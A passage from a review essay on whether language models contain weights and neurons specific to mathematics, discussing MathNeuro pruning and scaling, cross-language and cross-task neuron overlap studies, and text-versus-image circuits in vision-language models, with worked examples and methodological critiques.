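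The arithmetic studies did not measure the damage to other abilities. Naganna and colleagues write that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively unaffected, but they attribute this to earlier work and did not test it. Nikankin and colleagues measured only arithmetic, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* measured only addition and the calendar tasks. A simple next step would be to switch off the 28 neurons and test how well the model completes dates, page numbers and prices that require no calculation.

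## Weights that matter for word problems but not for other tasks

Christ and colleagues did measure the damage to other abilities. They tested mathematics with school word problems instead of single sums, and removed individual weights instead of whole neurons. Each neuron has thousands of weights, so their method, MathNeuro, can in principle remove the ones a neuron uses for mathematics and keep the rest.

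### How MathNeuro selects weights

The method begins with a score for every weight in the attention and feed-forward matrices:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight that connects input $j$ to unit $i$. $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the Euclidean length of the list of values that input $j$ takes across a text, so a small weight can score highly if its input is very active. The score comes from Wanda, a compression method that deletes the weights with the lowest scores because the model will hardly miss them. MathNeuro looks at the highest scores instead:

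1. Add up each weight's scores over 500 GSM8K problems.
2. Do the same for 500 samples of other text, either from RACE, a reading comprehension test (unrelated to the neuron-scoring method of the same name), or from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.
3. In each layer, list the top K% of weights for each kind of text.
4. Keep the weights that are on the mathematics list but not on the other list.

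The experimenter then either prunes these weights, which means setting them to zero, or scales them up slightly.

In a toy example, two neurons, A and B, read the same three inputs. The inputs have lengths 10, 4 and 1 on mathematical text, and 10, 1 and 4 on other text.

| Weight | Size | Score on mathematics | Score on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, input 1 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A, input 2 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
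| A, input 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, input 1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, input 2 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| B, input 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

If each list holds two weights, the mathematics list contains A's weights for inputs 1 and 2. The other list contains A's weight for input 1 and B's weight for input 3. The filter keeps only A's weight for input 2. Pruning changes that weight from 0.9 to 0, and scaling by 1.1 changes it to 0.99. Neither changes A's weight for input 1, which has the highest score on both kinds of text.

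The filter compares a weight's rank on two lists, so a weight can pass even if its two scores are nearly equal. If input 2 had a length of 3.9 on other text, A's weight for it would score 3.5 on that text and 3.6 on mathematics. It would still count as specific to mathematics, because B's weight for input 3 would keep it off the list for other text. The score is based on activity alone, so the case for MathNeuro depends on what happens after pruning.

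### What pruning does to mathematics and to other tasks

Christ and colleagues tested Phi 1.5 and the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. They repeated each experiment five times with different samples and scored the models on 200 GSM8K problems. Pruning the selected weights almost eliminated correct answers in all five models. Scores on RACE and MMLU fell about as much as after pruning the same number of random weights.

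Without the filter, pruning the top weights for mathematics also destroyed the other abilities, and GSM8K performance disappeared even at the smallest cut-off, 0.01%. This fits evidence that a model collapses when it loses a few vital units. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that zeroing "super weights" in OLMo-1B raises perplexity 3,663-fold, and that the same nine weight positions cause the largest activation spikes in every one of 1,000 Wikipedia samples. Weights like these would score highly on any text, so the filter should remove them.

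In *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages*, Shomali, Victor and colleagues (2026) applied the method to three models and reported the relative changes in accuracy. The table shows their English results for a 1% cut-off, converted to percentage accuracy. RACE and MMLU questions have four options, so the last column compares the loss with the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

| Model | Other test | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | Other test before | Other test after | Share of margin lost on other test |
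|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | RACE | 34.0 | 1.3 | 37.9 | 37.1 | 6% |
| | MMLU | 34.0 | 2.5 | 45.8 | 40.2 | 27% |
| Qwen3 4B | RACE | 73.5 | 2.0 | 41.4 | 40.2 | 7% |
| | MMLU | 73.5 | 2.5 | 71.0 | 66.2 | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RACE | 76.5 | 1.5 | 44.8 | 42.7 | 11% |
| | MMLU | 76.5 | 0.7 | 67.9 | 62.4 | 13% |

This effect is much more selective than the one in Cui and colleagues' experiment, where scores fell to zero on every benchmark. However, the test in each row also supplied the text for the filter, so the method should spare that task best. Christ and colleagues therefore tested the pruned models on eight tasks not used in the selection. Pruning destroyed performance on three further sets of mathematical problems, but the models mostly kept their ability to answer commonsense questions and predict Wikipedia text.

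For Llama 3.2 1B, Christ and colleagues got the best results with a cut-off of 15%, which left only 1.51% of the model's weights after filtering with MMLU and 1.84% with RACE. Only about an eighth of the weights on the mathematics list remained after filtering, so most of the weights that are highly active on word problems are also highly active on other text. Shomali and colleagues used an even smaller set, with a cut-off of 0.1%, and reduced the same model's GSM8K accuracy by 81.5% and its RACE accuracy by 0.8%.

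### Written solutions are easier to break than multiple-choice answers

GSM8K requires a written solution, whereas RACE and MMLU only require a choice between four options. Some of the apparent specificity could come from this difference in format.

*The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on the same questions in written-answer and multiple-choice form after deleting half its weights with Wanda. The model lost 21% of the accuracy it could lose on written answers and 5% on multiple choice. Often the right answer had only dropped from the most likely next token to the third or fourth most likely. *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the greater loss on written answers to the conversion of logits into probabilities, which amplifies small disturbances that then persist from token to token. In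 an extreme case, removing OLMo-7B's super weights raised its perplexity from under 10 to about 42,000, but its accuracy on four-option science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%.

Errors also compound across the steps of a word problem. If a solution has four steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it solves 81% of the problems. At 80% per step, it solves 41%.

Format is probably not the whole explanation, though, because pruning also hurt performance on MathQA, a multiple-choice test that was one of Christ and colleagues' additional mathematical tests. A pruned Llama 3.2 1B could also still write several coherent sentences about a medical question, but on a word problem about saving for a wallet, it kept repeating that a girl's grandparents had given her $15. This looks like a breakdown in writing the solution as much as an error in arithmetic.

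Testing the model on single sums, which have one-token answers, would help to separate the two. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) used such a test after removing whole layers and found that arithmetic itself had got worse. Another useful control would be to prune the weights that are on the reading list but not on the mathematics list. These weights also have high scores, so they are a fairer comparison than random weights. If GSM8K accuracy stayed about the same without them, the case that the mathematics weights are specific to mathematics would be much stronger.

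### Scaling the weights up, and why pruning sometimes helped

Christ and colleagues also multiplied the selected weights by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in the 8B model. GSM8K accuracy rose by three to six percentage points, a relative gain of 4% to 17%. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, multiplying by factors between 1.01 and 1.05 raised accuracy by a relative 5% to 35%. RACE and MMLU scores hardly changed.

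I would not put much weight on the GSM8K gains.

 

The gains amount to 6 to 12 more correct answers on 200 test problems, and Christ and colleagues report only the best result from several cut-offs and scaling factors. Scaling random weights also helped some models. In Shomali and colleagues' experiments, the largest gain in English was 9.7%, for Llama 3.2 1B, while the changes in the two larger models ranged from −1.4% to +2.4%. Where scaling helped, it mostly corrected the arithmetic and left the reasoning unchanged. In one solution, the model added 204, 160 and 330 and got 734 before scaling and 694, the correct sum, afterwards.

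Pruning also sometimes raised accuracy. At the smallest cut-off, which removes at most about a thousand weights, pruning improved Llama 3.2 1B's English GSM8K score by 9.7%, the same as the best gain from scaling. A gain of this size from scaling is therefore weak evidence that the amplified weights do arithmetic.

In the most striking case, pruning about 16,000 weights from Qwen3 4B raised its English score from 73.5% to 87.7%. The scoring program required the phrase "The answer is" followed by a number, as in the worked examples in the prompt. The intact model tended not to follow the examples and wrote long solutions in its own style, some of which reached the length limit. The pruned model followed the examples more closely. Under a lenient scoring rule that accepts other formats, the gain was only 4.7%. When the filter used text from MMLU, the strict score rose by 8.8% but the lenient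 score fell by 13.3%. So most of the improvement came from a change of format. At a cut-off of 1%, however, both scores fell by more than 95%, which format can't explain.

### A small share of weights can involve many neurons

Christ and colleagues found about the same number of selected weights in every layer of Llama 3.2 1B, and concluded that mathematical reasoning is spread throughout the model. Their method partly guarantees this even count, because it takes the same top share of weights from each layer and only the filter can create differences. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) provides stronger evidence for the conclusion. It reports that removing early or middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B lowered the model's MathQA score, while accuracy on commonsense questions depended on a narrower range of layers.

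Within a layer, 1.84% of the weights could be spread evenly, with some in every neuron, or they could be all the weights of 1.84% of the neurons.

The scoring formula suggests a mixture of these patterns. All the neurons in a layer take input from the same coordinates of the residual stream, so a coordinate that is especially active on mathematical text raises the scores of input weights in every neuron. For output weights, $X_j$ is the activation of the neuron itself, so a neuron that is especially active on word problems has higher scores for all its output weights. The selected input weights will therefore tend to be scattered across many neurons, and the selected output weights to cluster in a few. Christ and colleagues counted the weights by layer, not by neuron, so their 1.84% can't be compared with the 28 addition neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild*.

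### The same problems in four languages

Shomali and colleagues ran MathNeuro separately in English, German, French and Hindi. They used machine translations of the tests and checked about a tenth of the translations by hand. The selected weights overlapped partially between languages, most strongly in the middle layers. The overlap was well above the study's chance baseline except in the first and last few layers. It was largest between French and German and smallest between English and Hindi.

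The baseline assumes that the lists for mathematics and for other text are independent, but they are largely the same. A weight's size is the same in every language, so a large weight is likely to be selected in all four, whatever the text is about. Selecting weights for reading instead of mathematics and measuring their overlap between languages would show how much of the sharing is specific to mathematics.

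English had the most selected weights, followed by German and French, and then Hindi. This roughly matches the models' accuracy, which for Llama 3.2 1B was 34.0% in English, 23.5% in German, 18.5% in French and 14.5% in Hindi. Shomali and colleagues suggest that the model has a more distributed and resilient circuit for mathematics in English. There is a simpler way to read the count, because both lists have a fixed length:

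$$\text{selected weights} = \text{length of the mathematics list} - \text{weights on both lists}$$

If the lists for mathematical and ordinary text each have 1,000 weights and share 850 in English and 900 in Hindi, the method selects 150 weights in English and 100 in Hindi. The two kinds of text therefore activate more similar weights in Hindi. This could be because the model has less specialised machinery for Hindi mathematics, but the script or the translations might also make the model process all Hindi text more similarly.

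Unequal set sizes also limit the overlap. In this example, the Jaccard overlap between English and Hindi could not exceed 100/150, or 67%, even if every Hindi weight were in the English set. Shomali and colleagues note that this limit may explain why Hindi overlapped more with German and French than with English in many layers. They also suggest that the model uses some common pathways for languages other than English.

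### Gradual loss and sudden loss

To test whether a few of the selected weights account for most of the drop in accuracy, Shomali and colleagues pruned random subsets of them, with three draws at each subset size. Accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the fraction pruned, and the three draws gave similar results.

The similarity between draws matters as much as the straight line. Suppose everything depended on one decisive weight. A random half of the set would include it half of the time, so average accuracy over many draws would fall by half, just as in a proportional decline. But each individual draw would either destroy the ability or leave it intact. If $m$ weights contribute equally and the experimenter prunes a fraction $f$ of them, the standard deviation of the share of the ability lost is about

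$$\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{m}}$$

With half of the set pruned, the standard deviation between draws is 50 percentage points for one weight, 10 points for 25 weights and 1.6 points for 1,000. Low variation between draws is therefore evidence against a few decisive weights, but it can't show whether a thousand weights contribute or a million.

The curve would have a different shape if a few weights could substitute for one another, as the four critical units of Llama 3.2 3B can. With four such weights, a random half of the set would include all of them only one time in 16, so accuracy would stay high for most of the curve and then drop steeply.

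Mathematical ability could still depend on a few dozen neurons. A random half of the selected weights includes about half of those in each neuron, so pruning at random would weaken these neurons gradually, and accuracy might decline just as smoothly. Pruning the selected weights of one neuron at a time would test this more directly.

Removing whole neurons can reduce mathematical accuracy more steeply. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) ranked the feed-forward neurons in the 1.5B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct by how much more active they were on GSM8K than on question answering and dialogue. Removing the top 5% nearly destroyed the models' mathematical ability, and removing the top 10% reduced accuracy to zero, with incoherent output. Answers to the other tasks stayed fairly similar to those of the intact models. Removing the bottom 10%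 lowered the 7B model's GSM8K score only from 94.5% to 92.2%, and removing the bottom 35% lowered it to 57.9%. Removing these low-ranked neurons harmed question answering and dialogue most.

This two-way pattern is good evidence of specialisation. If mathematics were more fragile than other abilities, it should have declined more in both cases. All the tasks also required written answers, which reduces the problem of format, although similarity to the original output is a coarse measure of quality. But the set is not small, since 10% of the 7B model's feed-forward neurons is about 53,000. Siam and colleagues removed neurons in steps of about 5%, or 27,000, so their results can't show whether the ability fades over thousands of neurons or disappears with the loss of a few.

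## Neurons for formal reasoning compared with those for language, physical and social reasoning

The pruning experiments compare mathematics with a few other abilities, whereas Han and colleagues located the most important feed-forward neurons for 46 tasks and measured how much these sets of neurons overlap. They did this in six text models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Twenty of the tasks test formal reasoning: nine are arithmetic, four are logic, and seven involve computer code or simple algorithms such as sorting. Another eight test language, nine test physical reasoning, and nine test social reasoning. A physical task might be to predict whether a rubber duck floats or sinks, and a social task might be to predict how someone feels after losing a competition.

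### Scoring neurons on pairs of problems

Each task consists of pairs of prompts that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Han and colleagues scored the neurons by attribution patching and added up the scores over all the pairs in a task. On each pair, the score is the first activation minus the second, times the gradient (how strongly the activation affects the first answer's lead over the second). A positive score means that the neuron's activation on the first prompt supports the right answer. With made-up values, three neurons might score like this on 86 + 15 (101) and 86 + 16 (102):

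| What the neuron promotes | Activation on 86 + 15 | Activation on 86 + 16 | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd results | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Even results | 0.2 | 1.8 | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Results from 100 to 109 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first two neurons both help separate 101 from 102. The third scores zero on this pair, although it helps the model reach 101. It would have a nonzero score on a pair with the answers 101 and 96.

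This should exclude the always-active units whose loss makes a model collapse, but it also removes much of what different tasks have in common. If two tasks have little overlap by this measure, the model uses different neurons to tell their answers apart, though it may still rely on the same neurons for much else.

### How much two tasks share

For each task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons (1,311 to 2,523, depending on the model). The average unnormalised Jaccard overlap is 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%.

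| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

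(The last two columns are from an ablation test described below.)

An overlap of 14.2% means that two formal tasks typically share about a quarter of their top neurons. The results therefore suggest 20 sets of neurons that resemble one another more than they resemble the sets for other domains, rather than a single set for formal reasoning.

The overall averages mostly reflect formal reasoning, because it has the most tasks. Of the 290 pairs of tasks from the same domain, 190 are pairs of formal tasks.

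Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. The accuracy figures in this table are for Qwen2.5-32B only and give each domain equal weight:

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap by chance | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
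| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

The domains are most distinct at the top of the ranking. At a 5% cut-off, the overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap between them. Larger sets overlap more by chance, but this explains little of the change, since subtracting the chance overlap raises the ratio only to about 1.5. Neurons further down the ranking therefore seem less specialised. Finding a small, specific set depends partly on using a strict cut-off, and the larger sets that account for more of the ability are less specific.

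### Arithmetic, logic and code

Formal reasoning covers much more than mathematics, and Han and colleagues don't report separate averages for arithmetic, logic and code. They report that tasks of the same type, such as arithmetic in different formats, use the same neurons, and that mathematics and code share substantially more neurons than mathematics and physical reasoning do.

The average overlap of 14.2% could conceal large differences between types of formal task. Of the 190 pairs of formal tasks, 63 are of the same type (both arithmetic, for example) and 127 are of different types. If same-type pairs overlapped by 30% and the rest by 6%, the average would still be about 14%, and arithmetic would have a fairly distinct set of neurons. If every pair overlapped by 14%, arithmetic would not stand out from other formal reasoning. The averages can't distinguish between these cases, but the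 overlap matrix that the researchers computed can.

Some of the overlap between arithmetic and code could also arise because tasks in both have numerical answers. About 13 of the 20 formal tasks have such answers, including some of the code tasks. A neuron that makes even numbers more likely as outputs could help the model both do a sum and predict what a short program prints, even if it works out the two answers quite differently.

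Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, controlled for this in five models with about 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the following tasks, among others:

- calculating 2 * 1 + 3, written in symbols
- calculating the same expression, written in words
- converting the expression from symbols into words
- converting it from words into symbols
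- naming the part of an expression to calculate first, such as 2 * 5 in 6 + 2 * 5

The circuits for the two calculation tasks had relatively high overlap, as did those for the two conversion tasks. The calculation circuits were not notably similar to the conversion circuits, even when the input expression was the same. So the circuits depend on what the model has to do with the numbers, not only on which symbols it reads or writes.

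But the circuit for finding the first part to calculate could not fully solve the calculation tasks, and the calculation circuit could not fully solve that task either. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may not work through an expression step by step as people do. The result is also evidence against a single set for mathematics, since knowing the order of operations is surely part of it. (These circuits consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so they don't show which neurons inside a block matter.)

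### Whether similar wording explains the domains

Tasks in the same domain also use similar words. Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social problems mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether the wording alone would sort the tasks into the same four groups. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Grouping the tasks by neuron overlap scored 0.78. Grouping them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 with the best of four measures, which compared the meaning of whole sentences.

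In a regression that controlled for sentence meaning, two tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than two in different domains, but the difference was only 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the three cruder measures. Similar meaning therefore seems to explain much of the overlap, but not all of it.

Han and colleagues also ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which can't do most of the tasks. It got both versions of a problem right for 77% of the language pairs but only 3% of the formal ones. The formal score is below the 25% expected from random guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer for both versions. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, GPT-2's ratio was only 1.6. If the prompts alone produced the pattern, GPT-2 should show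 it more clearly than it does. But GPT-2 is 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, so a large model at an early stage of training would be a closer comparison.

### Misleading the neurons and removing them

To test whether the neurons affect answers, Han and colleagues selected them on one task and changed their activations during another. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its value on the other version of the same problem. On 86 + 15, for example, the neurons would get their activations from 86 + 16.

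Disabling neurons selected on one formal task lowered accuracy on other formal tasks by 32.0 percentage points on average, and accuracy in other domains by 3.0 points. Disabling neurons selected on language, physical or social tasks lowered formal accuracy by 1.9 points. The experiments had no control with random neurons, but neurons that matter for another ability are arguably a stricter comparison. The results for social reasoning were in the same direction but not statistically significant.

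These losses overstate how much the models need the neurons, because the replaced activations actively support a wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues compared three ways of changing neurons selected on formal tasks:

| New activation | Accuracy lost on other formal tasks | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the other version | 32.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Average value | 8.0 points | 0.6 points |
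| Zero | 6.2 points | 0.7 points |

The loss is about 9 to 13 times as large within formal reasoning as outside it, whichever method is used, so the evidence for specificity is robust. The evidence that formal reasoning depends on these neurons is much weaker. Without them, the model loses only six to eight points on formal tasks other than the one used to select the neurons. Presumably other neurons perform much of the same computation, as in Nikankin and colleagues' account of arithmetic, where several heuristics support each answer. The loss on the selection task is probably larger, but Han and colleagues did not report it.

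They also zeroed a larger set of neurons in Qwen2.5-32B, the top 5% for a domain, and asked the model how heat affects a rubber band. With its language neurons zeroed, the model made grammatical mistakes but got the physics right. Zeroing its physical-reasoning neurons instead left its English correct but made it get the physics wrong. This is only one example, but it shows selective damage that couldn't be seen if the model had collapsed completely.

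### A shared pattern without shared neurons

The six models agree closely on which tasks have similar neurons. Han and colleagues measured this agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings, and found an average of 0.70 between models. This means that if one pair of tasks (such as addition and multiplication) overlaps more than another (such as sorting and logic) in one model, the same is true in another model about 85% of the time.

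The division into four domains explains only part of this agreement. If the models' rankings shared only the pattern that every pair within a domain overlaps more than every pair between domains, and were otherwise random, tau would be about 0.40.

Two models can each use overlapping sets of neurons for addition and multiplication, and different ones for addition and social reasoning, without having any neurons in common with each other. To find out whether they do, researchers would have to match neurons across the models by their activations, as Gurnee and colleagues did for GPT-2.

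Kisako and colleagues found a looser agreement across their five models. In each model, they grouped tasks by which other tasks each task's circuit could solve. The average adjusted Rand index between two models' groupings was 0.45 to 0.63, depending on the number of groups. This is also evidence of a shared organisation, but the study did not try to match components between models.

### Studies that found less separation

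Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, found that tasks did not clearly group by how much their circuits overlapped. They compared five tasks on grammar and word meaning with five on reasoning and knowledge, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They enlarged each task's circuit until it recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The median overlap was 15% between two language tasks, 11% between two reasoning or knowledge tasks, and 11% between tasks from different groups.

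One of the reasoning tasks was to complete a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18" with a later year. In Llama 3 8B, the circuit for this task did not overlap especially strongly with the circuit for plain arithmetic. Comparing numbers and adding them are both elementary mathematics, so this result directly challenges the idea of a single set of neurons for mathematics.

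The two studies differ in many ways, including the size of the models and the kind of component they counted. The choice of tasks probably matters too, because averaging overlap across close variants makes a domain look more unified than averaging across varied tasks. Most of Han and colleagues' arithmetic tasks are close variants, such as adding two or three numbers in symbols or words. Hanna and colleagues had few such variants, but the closest pair, naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, overlapped by 43%.

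The arithmetic results also call for caution because they may depend on how a model tokenizes numbers. Hanna and colleagues tested plain arithmetic only in Llama 3 because some other models split numbers into single digits. In those models, the answers 101 and 102 begin with the same token, so the model does not yet have to distinguish them just before the answer, where Han and colleagues measured activations. It is unclear how much this affected Han and colleagues' arithmetic scores.

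Hanna and colleagues did find a separation when they tested how well one task's circuit could perform another task. Circuits for language tasks recovered a median of 11% of the performance on other language tasks, and circuits for the non-language tasks recovered a median of 14% on one another. Between the two groups, the medians were 1% and 5%. Kisako and colleagues also found that this test separated arithmetic from language more clearly than the overlap between circuits did. They warn that low overlap need not mean independence, because a few shared connections may matter a lot to both tasks.

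Studies that borrow a method from brain research have had less success with reasoning than with language. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) looked for units that respond more strongly to one kind of text than to another. These units are coordinates of the residual stream after each layer, not neurons. To find language units, the researchers compared responses to sentences and to strings of made-up words. Zeroing the top 1% of these units severely damaged language in all ten models tested. To find reasoning units, they compared responses to hard and easy sums, then tested the effect of ablating those units on a multiple-choice version of MATH. They expected greater losses on harder problems than random ablation would cause, but only three of the ten models clearly showed this.

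In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) extended the experiment to 11 text models and five vision-language models. Zeroing the units that responded most to hard sums did not reduce performance significantly more than zeroing random units, either on MATH or on two benchmarks with images. On MATH, zeroing the least responsive units reduced performance the most. Zeroing the units selected for hard sums also reduced performance on questions about other people's beliefs more than zeroing the units selected for those questions did.

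These failures may come more from the selection method than from the models. A neuron that adds numbers is active on easy sums as well as hard ones, so subtracting its activation on easy sums from its activation on hard ones could remove it from the list. The remaining units may respond to longer numbers or to difficulty in general. The method also doesn't test whether a unit affects the answer. Hanna and colleagues add that differences in activation tend to pick out coordinates with unusually large values, and that removing these can damage a model whatever their normal function. This may also explain part of the result for language. After the ablation, Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool".

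### The comparison with brain networks

Han and colleagues took their four domains from research on the human brain, where different networks support language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. They conclude that language models develop the same modular organisation. The match is suggestive, but they acknowledge that they assigned many tasks to a brain network without recordings of brain activity during those tasks. They also set the number of clusters to four, so the clustering can't show that four is the natural number of divisions.

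They link formal reasoning to the multiple demand network, a brain network that is active in difficult tasks of many kinds. A close match with this network would therefore be evidence for a general reasoning system, not a mathematical one. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* instead reports that language models lack the highly localised specialisation of some biological systems and partly resemble the more distributed organisation of bird and small-mammal brains.

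Han and colleagues suggest that specialisation develops because it prevents interference. To predict the next word of a detective story, a model may have to track a suspect's motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. Separate neurons keep the two from getting mixed up and allow training to improve one ability without disturbing another. They don't test this explanation. If it is right, it should also apply within mathematics, since a model solving a word problem has to track quantities, choose operations and calculate, often within the same few sentences.

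## The same sum given as text and as an image

Llama 3 8B uses many of the same neurons in its late layers whether a sum is written in symbols, code or words, but all three are text. A vision-language model can also receive the sum as an image. Cui and colleagues could not show whether the language backbone uses the same neurons for text and images, because they gave word problems to one model and geometry problems with diagrams to another.

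Two studies have given one model the same problem as text and as an image. Together they suggest that the model takes in the two forms with largely different components, and that the two computations become more alike as it nears an answer.

### One task, two circuits

In their vision-language study, Nikankin and colleagues built five tasks, each with a text and an image version, and ran them on Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. In the counting task, the model gets either a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of objects, and has to count the items of one kind. In the arithmetic task, it gets a calculation with two two-digit numbers, either typed or shown in large black print on a white background. The other three tasks are to name the colour of an object from its place in a row, to recall a fact about a person or landmark, and to judge whether a scene is happy,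 sad or neutral.

Each prompt has three parts: the data (the list or the picture), the query (the question about the data), and the generation position (the last token before the answer). The query and the last token are the same in the text and image versions.

A component in this study is an attention head or a neuron at one position. A neuron that matters at five positions counts as five components, so a circuit with 7% of the components does not necessarily contain 7% of the neurons.

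The researchers scored the components with a refined form of attribution patching. They paired each prompt with a random prompt from the same task that has a different answer, and averaged the gradient over five inputs between the two. This reduces the error from assuming that the effect is linear. They then enlarged the circuit until its faithfulness exceeded 80%, giving every component outside it the activation from the other prompt.

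These are the results for the two mathematical tasks:

| Task | Model | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image | Circuit size, text | Circuit size, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-VL-7B | 99.2% | 67.6% | 1% | 3% |
| | Pixtral-12B | 25.7% | 22.7% | 6% | 7% |
| | Gemma-3-12B | 99.0% | 87.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Counting | Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3% | 70.9% | 5% | 8% |
| | Pixtral-12B | 49.3% | 66.1% | 7% | 20% |
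| | Gemma-3-12B | 89.3% | 73.4% | 5% | 20% |

In every model, arithmetic needs a smaller circuit than counting, and text needs a smaller circuit than images. The larger circuits for images are unsurprising, because an image takes up many more positions than a short text. Arithmetic may need a smaller circuit than counting because the model only has to read a few large digits in an image of a printed sum.

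Pixtral's arithmetic results deserve little weight because it gets only about a quarter of the sums right. As in the study of plain sums, a circuit can have high faithfulness even when the model's answer is wrong. The arithmetic circuits also cover only the first digit of the answer, because all three models split numbers into single digits. For 56 + 14, the circuit produces only the 7 in 70.

Nikankin and colleagues report average circuit sizes of 7% for text and 15% for images across all five tasks, but the sizes they list for individual tasks average 5% and 13%.

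### Where the two circuits overlap

On average, a task's text and image circuits share 18% of their components. After correction for chance, the overlap is close to zero at the data, 12% at the query and 38% at the generation position. The values for individual tasks appear only as bars in a chart, so there are no separate percentages for arithmetic and counting.

The data positions have almost nothing in common, which makes sense because a typed "56" arrives as two familiar tokens, while a printed 56 arrives as vectors for patches of black and white. Text positions have no counterparts in an image, so Nikankin and colleagues ignored position here and compared only which heads and neurons appeared.

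That makes the correction for chance harder to interpret. If a neuron had a 5% chance of being in the circuit at each of 100 image positions, it would appear at one or more of them 99% of the time. Two such random circuits would contain nearly the same neurons, so no overlap could be much above chance. Real circuits are not random like this, but the near-zero figure would be easier to judge next to the uncorrected one.

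The 12% at the query is more surprising, because the words there are identical in both versions. But the data come before the query in the prompt, so attention may already have added information from the list or picture to the vectors at these positions.

Nikankin and colleagues got the 38% overlap at the generation position by averaging the overlap for attention heads with the overlap for neurons. They calculated the two separately because neurons are so much more numerous that they would otherwise dominate the result. In a model with the dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B, 784 heads would count as much as 530,432 neurons. An average of 38% could come from 38% for both, or from 60% for heads and 16% for neurons.

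A difference in circuit size also limits the overlap. Gemma's counting circuits contain 5% of the components for text and 20% for images. Even if the positions corresponded one to one and the text circuit lay entirely inside the image circuit, the Jaccard overlap would be 5/20, or 25%. The correction for chance does not remove this limit, because it compares each result with a perfect overlap of 100%. A low overlap can therefore mean that the image version needs extra components beyond those it shares with text.

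Gemma uses largely separate circuits for text and image sums, even though it was trained on images from the start. The same is true of Qwen2-VL, whose backbone started as a text model.

### Exchanging parts of the circuits

Different components can do the same job. To test for this, Nikankin and colleagues took one part of the text circuit, replaced it with the corresponding part of the image circuit, and measured whether the mixed circuit still worked. They also did the reverse. For the query part, the score is

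$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[F(D_T \cup Q_I \cup G_T;\ \text{text prompts}) + F(D_I \cup Q_T \cup G_I;\ \text{image prompts})\Big]$$

$F$ is faithfulness, and $D$, $Q$ and $G$ are the components at the data, query and generation positions. The subscript $T$ marks components from the text circuit, and $I$ marks those from the image circuit. The researchers rescaled the score so that the original circuit gets 1 and a circuit with random components in the exchanged part gets 0.

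Swapping the query or generation parts left the mixed circuits close to their original faithfulness. Swapping the data parts reduced faithfulness to the level of random components, even though the researchers let each swapped component act at every data position.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the query and generation parts perform the same functions for text and images with mostly different components, so the model has some redundancy. This is reasonable, but the low overlap may exaggerate the redundancy. The test exchanges only the lists of components, and each component still computes its activation from the current prompt. Two lists of 100 components with 21 in common have a Jaccard overlap of about 12%. If those 21 accounted for most of the faithfulness, and the other 79 in each list only raised it past 80%, the exchange would succeed without any redundancy. Running the model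 with only the common components would show which explanation is right.

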